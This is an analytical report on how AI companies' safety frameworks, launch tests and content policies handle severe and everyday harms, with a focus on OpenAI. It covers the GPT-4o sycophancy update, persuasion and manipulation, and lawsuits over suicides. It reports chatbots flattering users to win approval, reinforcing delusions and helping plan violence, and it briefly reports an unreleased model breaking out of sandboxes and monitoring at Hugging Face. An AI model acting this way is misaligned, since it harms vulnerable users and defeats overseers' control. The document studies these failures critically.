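A company can earn a high grade for its safety framework without having committed to stop when a model looks dangerous. The Future of Life Institute found that the four companies with the highest grades for Safety Frameworks (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their systems approached certain danger thresholds.

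Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's revised framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer said Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Another thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

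Yet Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. Reviewers still considered its framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and outside reviews of its risk reports. Detail is a reasonable basis for a grade, but the grade then combines how thoroughly a company has thought about a risk with how firmly it has committed to act. The commitment probably matters more for carry-over between kinds of risk. If a company has a rule that a failed test stops a launch, it could extend that rule to its self-harm tests, but it could not do the same with a detailed account of an engineered pandemic.

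Leaders' public concern isn't a good substitute for such a rule either. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But all three made their support conditional on several well-resourced companies in different countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms.

### How chatbots did in other people's tests

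Tests that put the same situations to several companies' chatbots avoid some of these problems. They measure what the chatbot does, so a company can't improve its result by answering a questionnaire. A rater who scores transcripts against fixed criteria is also less prone to a halo effect. These tests cover only present-day harms, but we can compare their results with the Index's grades for severe risk.

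For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, researchers from a Singapore government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI had a language model play six characters in suicidal crisis, including a teenage boy and an elderly widow, in 20-turn conversations with chatbots. A second model checked each chatbot reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as glorifying suicide or discouraging human contact. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 showed five or more instances of harmful behaviour in 10.0 percent of conversations, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 16.7 percent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 35.8 percent and xAI's Grok 4.3 in 82.5 percent. The four companies rank in the same order for Safety Frameworks.

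Grok did badly even though it recognised the risk in 85 percent of conversations. Once the character began planning a suicide, all of Grok's conversations reached the threshold of five harmful instances, compared with 65 percent when the character was only thinking about it. Even Claude had at least one harmful instance in 46.7 percent of conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked the replies, so there may be some bias towards particular developers.

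The ranking is less consistent in a different test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Every chatbot at first urged the user to seek outside help, such as a crisis line. The scripted user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating it through almost all ten. The table compares these results with those of the Singapore test and gives a range where the refusal test covered several of a company's models.

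| Company | Suicide test: conversations with five or more harmful instances | Refusal test: still recommending help after ten refusals | Refusal test: replies asking about the user's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10.0% | 0% | 91–100% |
| OpenAI | 16.7% | 0–66% | 97–99% |
| Google | 35.8% | 4–99% | 2–50% |
| xAI | 82.5% | 91% | 11% |

xAI looks good on persistence and Anthropic looks worst. Ranking the companies by how often their chatbots ask whether the user is safe again gives an order close to that of the Index. Nepal and colleagues say it is unclear how persistent a chatbot should be. They think dropping the subject after one refusal is hard to justify, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly repeated its advice and rarely asked about safety. The least persistent chatbots also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support, which goes against the usual training for people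 who help someone in a crisis. So neither high nor low persistence is clearly safe, and a company's rank depends on which part of a good response the researchers count.

Google's models also vary widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still recommending help after ten refusals in 4 percent of conversations, compared with 99 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. OpenAI's models vary widely both on this test and in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test in which GPT-5.4 failed 58 percent of prompts, the worst result of any model, while the newer GPT-5.5 failed 21.7 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 31.9 percent and Claude Fable 5 only 2.3 percent. A single grade for a company hides differences this large between its models, and a shared company culture can't easily explain them.

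Tests on delusions also put the companies in a familiar order, with large differences between models from the same company. 404 Media reports that researchers at City University of New York and King's College London tested five models with an invented user who showed signs of psychosis. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026), Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely, while Grok, Gemini and OpenAI's older GPT-4o often reinforced the delusions.

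*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers replayed each conversation up to a certain point and let a different model write the next reply. A version of Grok 4.20 facilitated harm most often, in 11.6 percent of the relevant replies. A small model from Alibaba flattered users the least, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0 percent of relevant replies, compared with 63.2 percent for GPT-5.4. Evidently, a model that flatters users less is not necessarily better at discouraging harm. The researchers advise against comparing different companies' models, because the models came out at different times.

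A test of whether chatbots would help plan violence included Meta, which the suicide and delusion tests left out. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN to test ten chatbots in late 2025, using accounts that posed as 13-year-old boys. The 18 scenarios included school shootings and synagogue bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Eight of the ten chatbots were willing to help. Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused most of the time, and only Claude reliably tried to talk the user out of violence. Meta AI and the search chatbot Perplexity helped in virtually every interaction, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. DeepSeek ended a conversation about choosing a rifle by wishing the user "Happy (and safe) shooting!", according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI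 Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

Meta's result is consistent with its D- for current harms and suggests that its better grade for severe risk hadn't carried over to this kind of request. Carry-over should be easiest here, since refusing to help plan a shooting is much like refusing to help make a weapon. A lack of money doesn't explain the result, because Meta is far richer than Anthropic.

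Across these tests, Anthropic usually does best and xAI usually does badly, though their positions reverse on persistence in the refusal test. The usual order matches the Index, so a halo effect is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern. The companies in between are harder to rank. In the refusal test, models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba asked about the user's safety in 80 to 95 percent of their replies, far more often than those from Google or xAI. Yet Google and xAI have published safety frameworks, and none of the three Chinese companies has.

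## Persuasion and manipulation: which risks the safety frameworks cover

Companies write their safety frameworks for a short list of severe risks and leave most other harms to content policy, which works quite differently. A framework usually contains no commitments about how the company's chatbot will treat a suicidal user, for example.

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows that it matters a lot which policy covers a risk. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first safety framework in 2023 and moved it to other policies in 2025. In 2026 it listed a closely related risk, harmful manipulation, in a second framework that it wrote to comply with new laws.

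### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the second version of the company's main safety framework. Under it, OpenAI names a risk, sets a threshold, tests new models against the threshold, requires safeguards if a model reaches it, and then decides whether to release the model.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route to harm, and tests must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, which for OpenAI means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that three areas qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks,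 and AI systems that speed up AI research. Ziosi and colleagues point out that this early choice of scope affects everything after it, including which harms get attention and how a company measures success.

Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High for biology if it gives someone with basic technical training real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new agent, or could make a biological weapon from start to finish without human help. Before release, staff run automated tests that cover the stages of making a weapon. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get around the refusals. If the scores pass a level OpenAI set in advance, experts may investigate further.

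A model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, such as refusals that are hard to evade, monitoring of users, or limits on who gets access. A model at the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what they should be. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

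These rules have had some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at that level and needed stronger safeguards.

### How content policy works

Content policy starts with a rule about conduct. OpenAI's usage policies set out how people may use its products, and its Model Spec describes how its models should behave. Classifiers and human reviewers look for breaches, and the company can block a reply or suspend an account. A suspended user can usually appeal. Staff revise a rule when they find cases it handles badly or when the law changes.

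So a framework covers the worst that a whole model could do, while content policy mostly covers particular conversations and accounts. This gives content policy some advantages. A company can forbid something without first showing it might kill thousands of people, and the rule applies to weak models as well as powerful ones. Staff also constantly see real cases they can learn from.

But breaking a content rule rarely stops a launch. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the models already in use did not fully reflect the document. It said the same about a new version in October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. This gap doesn't break any promise, because OpenAI treats the Model Spec as something to train towards. Releasing a model with High biological capability and inadequate safeguards, however, would break the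 company's own framework. Companies do test some content rules before release, and OpenAI says it checks whether models refuse requests about building weapons. But content policies usually lack a published score that a model must reach and a named group that decides what happens if it doesn't.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It graded each on a scale from low to critical, partly so it could adjust its precautions as a risk grew.

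OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework, through the Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework itself, OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems it causes need solutions from society as a whole. As examples, OpenAI cited its work on technical standards for showing where content came from and its support for state laws on the subject.

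The point about severity follows from the definition, which counts only deaths, injuries and money. Changing how people vote does not in itself kill thousands of them or destroy hundreds of billions of dollars, so the definition excludes most political harm, however serious. OpenAI didn't go through its other criteria. Propaganda isn't new, but AI could make it far cheaper, and OpenAI counts a harm as new if nobody could previously cause it at that cost. It is also debatable whether the harm is beyond remedy, because a country can expose an influence campaign but may not be able to rerun the election.

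The argument about society is weaker. Standards for labelling content can help people recognise a faked video, but they do little about a chatbot that changes someone's mind over a long conversation, because that person already knows the words come from an AI system.

OpenAI also stopped tracking nuclear and radiological weapons, because nobody can fully study how to develop nuclear weapons without classified information. But it kept both as a research category, meaning a capability that might contribute to severe harm and for which it promised to develop better tests. It could have done the same with persuasion but did not. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, called this the one big change he was definitely not okay with. He had considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the first framework that other companies' frameworks lacked.

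The framework still covers some persuasion as a means to another harm. One of the research categories is long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. OpenAI's definition includes tricking people where the attack requires it. So the framework still applies to a model that talks an employee into revealing a password, but it leaves talking a million people out of voting to content policy.

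In Fortune (2025), Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a question for society and regulators, or fold it into its guidelines on model development and use. He thought it unclear how this would work in politics. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version's clearer structure, but said the framework was not "much of a commitment" because OpenAI mostly hadn't specified how certain it must be that its safeguards work. If that is right, the protection that persuasion lost was somewhat weaker than the framework's thresholds suggest.

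### Harmful manipulation in the 2026 framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One of the four "systemic" risks it lists is harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference.

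The new document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including incidents that kill more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Election interference would seldom reach even those thresholds. OpenAI therefore probably listed manipulation to follow European rules, not because it had reconsidered how severe the risk was. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

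OpenAI brought manipulation back without most of the procedure it applies to the other systemic risks. For cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, it describes three tiers of capability and gives examples of each. For manipulation, it gives only one short paragraph, which calls its approach "exploratory" because the subject is so new as a systemic risk. That explanation is strange, because OpenAI had begun grading persuasion more than two years earlier. OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, but it published them.

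| | Biological weapons, 2025 framework | Persuasion after April 2025 | Harmful manipulation, 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | High and Critical | None in the framework | None yet |
| Test before release | Automated tests, then expert study if needed | None required by the framework | OpenAI prefers monitoring after release |
| Safeguards | Adequate protection before release | Bans on political uses, investigations of misuse | A general duty to keep risk acceptable |
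| Who decides | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Not specified in the framework | No separate procedure for manipulation |

In principle, manipulation could still stop a launch, because OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining systemic risks exceed acceptable levels. But it judges what is acceptable partly by reviewing the tiers for each risk, and manipulation has none. The Safety Advisory Group could object to a highly manipulative model, but it would have no agreed standard to cite. Its objection might then be easy to dismiss, given that Silicon Valley Bank dismissed its risk staff's warning even though a stress test supported it.

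OpenAI has a reasonable argument for monitoring. A persuasive paragraph about taxes is harmless by itself, and no test of the model can show whether somebody will later post it from a thousand fake accounts. Investigators can spot such patterns in how people use the service, but only once a campaign has begun. A test before release could at least show whether a new model is much better than the last one at changing people's minds, which would help investigators decide how much harder to look. Searching for malicious users also won't catch a model that manipulates its user unprompted, for instance by encouraging emotional dependence.

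Some of OpenAI's general procedures could serve both kinds of risk. Its incident response plan covers many types of safety incident, so staff could handle an influence campaign and a cyberattack in similar steps, from taking the first report to searching for a root cause. This kind of practice seems likely to carry over, although it only helps after something has gone wrong.

### OpenAI's changes after the Hugging Face break-in

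In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to the concerns about Astra and to an unreleased model's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during testing, neither of which was related to persuasion.

OpenAI's new monitoring system checks every token (a small unit of text that a model processes) and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It requires roughly 20 percent more computing, which is a lot to devote to safety. OpenAI made the system compulsory when it trains its most capable models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour, and whenever Astra uses tools. The engineering might well be useful against manipulation too, but someone would have to decide what manipulation looks like, and it can happen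 in an ordinary conversation in which the model uses no tools.

It is less clear who will run the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

By November OpenAI had changed its reviews as well. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it is released to the public. A manipulation test would fit naturally into these reviews, since the people running them can already hold a model back. According to the post, OpenAI "may" review its decisions with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group received a report on every model covered. This difference may not mean much, since a blog post isn't a formal rule.

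In October OpenAI also reorganised the Model Spec, which now covers persuasion, around five values. One of these, human agency, requires models to help users make their own decisions. This requirement describes what is wrong with manipulation better than a count of deaths does. But Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

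### What twelve companies have committed to

Other companies' commitments are vague too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by copying what others already do.

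The gap was largest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75 percent but the median score was 20 percent. Governance ought to carry over most easily, because the same auditor or senior risk officer can check whether staff followed the rules on self-harm and the rules on pathogens. But the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Companies that haven't set up this oversight for severe risks can hardly extend it to content policy.

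Most of the twelve also scored close to zero on commitments to look for unfamiliar risks. They concentrated on categories they had already chosen, such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that works this way may be slow to notice that its chatbot manipulates people, because nobody has the job of looking for other risks.

These scores measure whether a company's documents contain a commitment, not how good the commitment is, and the researchers caution that companies may not act as their documents promise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) discusses a related danger in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use and which OpenAI has recently adopted. Safety engineers call the danger "paper safety", in which a document meant to test whether a system is safe becomes a formality that approves it. The paper compares AI models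 with aircraft engines, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not just because nothing went wrong in a final test.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a company can describe a danger well in its safety framework and still fail to act on it. OpenAI's 2025 framework warned that a model with strong cyber skills might get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so undermine its control of every other risk. Yet OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that broke out because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

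Vague wording in safety frameworks matters more now that laws refer to them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. A company that sets no threshold for manipulation cannot violate one, so the law may give companies a reason to promise less.

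### Whether frameworks should cover more

OpenAI defends its narrow scope by arguing that the most severe risks should get attention in proportion to their size. This argument has some merit. Everyday harms produce complaints, news stories and lawsuits, so they might take up most of a small group's time if it also had to review risks that haven't materialized, such as a pandemic. BP's experience at Texas City also supports handling severe risks on their own, which is why the Baker Panel wanted the company to measure and manage process safety separately.

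But the panel did not suggest that BP should stop measuring injuries or care less about preventing them. A narrow framework leaves the risks it doesn't list outside the company's strictest procedures. When OpenAI moved persuasion from its framework to content policy, the thresholds and the Safety Advisory Group's formal role no longer applied to it. This counts against the idea that a cautious company will apply the same discipline to every risk. OpenAI may run persuasion tests that it doesn't publish, but outsiders have no threshold to judge the results against.

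A company could keep separate thresholds and still use the same procedure for deciding. It could test for persuasion before each release, and let the Safety Advisory Group delay a launch over the results, without claiming that persuasion might kill thousands of people. The group would have more to read, and some launches would be later, but its weapons specialists could leave the persuasion tests to other people.

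Setting a threshold for manipulation would be harder because it would have to exclude honest argument. For pathogens, OpenAI can compare what a novice can do with a model's help to what a novice could have done with the tools of 2021. It could also measure how many people change their minds after talking to a model, but a model that persuaded smokers to quit would score high too. The trust and safety staff who already investigate influence operations probably have the most practice at distinguishing manipulation from honest argument.

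## OpenAI: flattery, users in distress and the tests before launch

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk. That month it also updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users too much. Researchers call this sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by tailoring its answers to please the people who rate them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which could be dangerous for someone in a crisis.

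The episode is useful evidence about carry-over because OpenAI explained in some detail how it tests a model before release. Its tests for severe risks could block a launch, but it had no such test for sycophancy.

### How the update changed GPT-4o

OpenAI shapes a chatbot's manner late in training. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure factors such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

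The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made the flattery worse in some cases. A shorter explanation published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

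Saltz and Leibowicz had listed being liked as one of the company goals that can conflict with a user's safety. In this update, OpenAI gave that goal more influence over the model's training. A thumbs-up records that someone enjoyed an answer, but it can't show whether following the answer left them worse off a month later.

### What the tests covered

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran automated tests of general usefulness, including maths, coding and chat. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. Staff also tested how models answered questions about suicide and health. If a model might be among the most capable, they tested for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to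 a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

The automated tests of the April update generally looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' misgivings justified holding back an update with good results, and it went ahead with the launch. The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the user trial more weight than the testers' judgement.

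The user trial was a particularly poor check for flattery. It relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, and the new reward signal had trained the model to get good feedback of this kind. A model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well in the trial.

OpenAI acknowledged that its process for reviewing general behaviour was "less robust and formalized" than its process for the safety risks it already tracked. The episode shows that the company had a formal way to stop a launch over bioweapons, but its only grounds for stopping one over flattery were testers' impressions. It doesn't show that OpenAI checked this update for bioweapons and forgot about flattery, because the company did not say whether it had run the severe-risk tests on it. It may not have needed to, since GPT-4o was almost a year old.

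In both the blocking tests for ordinary misuse and the tests for weapons, the danger came mainly from a user with bad intentions, and a good model refused to help. Sycophancy harms users who may have no bad intentions, through answers they welcome. A company that extends its weapons tests to other risks may therefore carry over the assumptions behind them. Keeping persuasion in the safety framework might not have helped, because a persuasion test measures whether a model changes people's minds, while a sycophantic model agrees with what they already think.

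OpenAI reacted quickly once the update was out. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI can withdraw an update, so a weak check before launch does less harm than it would with a bioweapon, which nobody can recall. OpenAI says that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. But this means that users are exposed to those problems first, and even a weekend is a long time for someone in crisis. After OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o, people still complained that the model was too agreeable, and several of the lawsuits against OpenAI concern it. OpenAI didn't remove GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT until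 13 February 2026.

### New grounds for blocking a launch

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a launch, "like we do other safety risks". These problems include hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and a bad personality. OpenAI said it would act on rough measurements or testers' judgement even when a user trial looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and that hands-on checks of behaviour deserved the weight it had always given to red-teaming.

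This is fairly direct evidence of a procedure carrying over, because OpenAI named its existing safety process as the model for the new rule. But the "other safety risks" include ordinary misuse as well as weapons, so the rule may be based as much on content policy as on the safety framework. OpenAI also didn't say what result would count as a failure or who would make the final decision.

The promise could do little about faults that OpenAI could not yet measure well. The company launched GPT-5 three months later, in August. It had some evidence that the new model was safer, as OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that GPT-5 gave over 25 percent fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. But the company was still working on better tests for users in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), an update to the company's published account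 of the model's safety testing, includes tests for emotional reliance and mental health that did not exist at the August launch. When OpenAI later ran these tests on the August version, the model gave acceptable replies in only 51 percent of the emotional reliance cases and 27 percent of the mental health cases.

OpenAI released an improved version of GPT-5 on 3 October. On 27 October, it said in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests already covered suicide and self-harm. OpenAI also estimated in the post how many people were affected and how much the model had improved.

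| | Users showing signs in a given week | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Automated test, August and October versions | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

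Even at the 500 million weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI reported in April, 0.15 percent is 750,000 people whose conversations contained explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Most of those conversations may have gone well, but the company evidently sees far more of this problem than the handful of cases in public incident records. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially because such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that some users appear in more than one category.

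The improvements are probably real but smaller than the automated tests suggest. OpenAI built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was almost certain to score low. A new version could score better partly because it fails on different cases. On the automated mental health test, the share of unacceptable replies fell from 73 to 8 percent, a cut of about 89 percent. The clinicians' ratings support the suspicion that this overstates the improvement. They showed a cut of only 39 percent, even though the clinicians compared the October version with GPT-4o, which OpenAI considered worse than the August version. The clinicians rated a different set of conversations, which may explain some of the gap, and they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

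OpenAI relied on more than 170 outside psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors for this work. They wrote ideal answers, rated the model's replies or advised on the approach. The need for clinicians supports the hypothesis that competence is specific to each risk. But OpenAI also decided to add their tests to its standard set, which supports the idea that procedures can spread.

The addendum also allows a rough check on whether improvement in one area of a model's behaviour spreads to others. Between August and October, the scores for mental health and emotional reliance rose by 65 and 47 percentage points. Of the 11 older categories of forbidden content, which include hate, threats and personal data, ten improved by only 1 to 13 points, and the score for extremism fell slightly. If training on distress made the model more careful in general, the effect was modest. OpenAI may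 also have worked on the other categories separately.

Making the tests standard also didn't guarantee that later models would do well with vulnerable users. GPT-5.4, released after the change, did badly in the child-safety test CAREBench. OpenAI has not published a score that a new model must reach on emotional reliance or mental health, so outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would stop a launch.

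### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted Adam's plans to take his own life, according to *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025) by Tech Justice Law, a group representing the family. They also allege, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length ahead of his safety.

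Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI, in its reply to the court that November, called the death a tragedy but said ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it. OpenAI also attributed the harm partly to his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

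A chatbot can repeat a helpline number and still do harm in the rest of its reply, so the figure of 100, even if it is right, doesn't show that ChatGPT handled the conversations well. It is for the court to decide whether ChatGPT did such harm here and whether it contributed to Adam's death.

The Raine family also argues in its complaint that OpenAI uses technology to block users who seek copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

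In a lawsuit from October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan make a similar argument about medical advice. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping it and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. They point out that the Model Spec treats refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm rule that users cannot override, while its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent attention. No court had ruled on the allegations when City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* appeared.

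If the plaintiffs are right about the copyright rules, OpenAI built a strict limit where its own legal interests were at stake, much as some technology platforms enforce strict gates against outages. However, recognising copyrighted text is easier than judging what a distressed person needs. The comparison with copyright is more persuasive when someone asks for a plan to stop epilepsy medication, because a chatbot could refuse to write the schedule and still talk to the person about seeing a doctor.

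### The lawsuits in late 2026

Many more people have sued since August 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a law blog, summarises eight of the early California cases, including Raine. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four of the complaints rely partly on a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiffs generally allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to create psychological dependence through features such as persistent memory and human-like displays of empathy, and released it without reasonable safety testing.

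San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, put twelve California cases under joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The court paused all twelve until a judge was assigned to manage them, and did not rule on the allegations. The group has continued to grow, and lawyers expected further cases filed that October to join it. One of those cases concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026).

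Other cases are proceeding in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, partly because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not find that ChatGPT had caused the deaths. In October, OpenAI asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that ChatGPT isn't a product and so can't be a defective one (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If California's courts accepted the same argument, it could seriously weaken the product liability claims there.

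Some of the suits concern decisions made inside the company, which matter more for carry-over than the wording of a chatbot's replies. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's account for planning gun violence. The company deactivated the account, but the attacker opened another. In thirty complaints, people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators considered the conversations a credible threat and recommended alerting the police, but that the team responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR (*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026) that the executive named in the complaints took no part in the original decision and that public relations was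 not a factor.

If the allegation is true, the monitoring worked and the investigators reported the danger, but they lacked the authority to make the company act. That would be the same weakness that Kroll and colleagues found at Silicon Valley Bank. A company could carry a good detection system over from one risk to another and still have this weakness. If Kwon is right, the people responsible for safety made a difficult decision that turned out badly, and the case is much weaker evidence about the company's priorities.

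According to Fortune (2025), another suit, over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, alleges that Altman "personally overrode safety objections" to release a product sooner. It also alleges that Microsoft approved a 2024 version of ChatGPT knowing that OpenAI had cut safety testing short. If proven, these claims would be stronger evidence of a shared cause than any single bad conversation, because an executive who can shorten one kind of safety test can probably shorten others.

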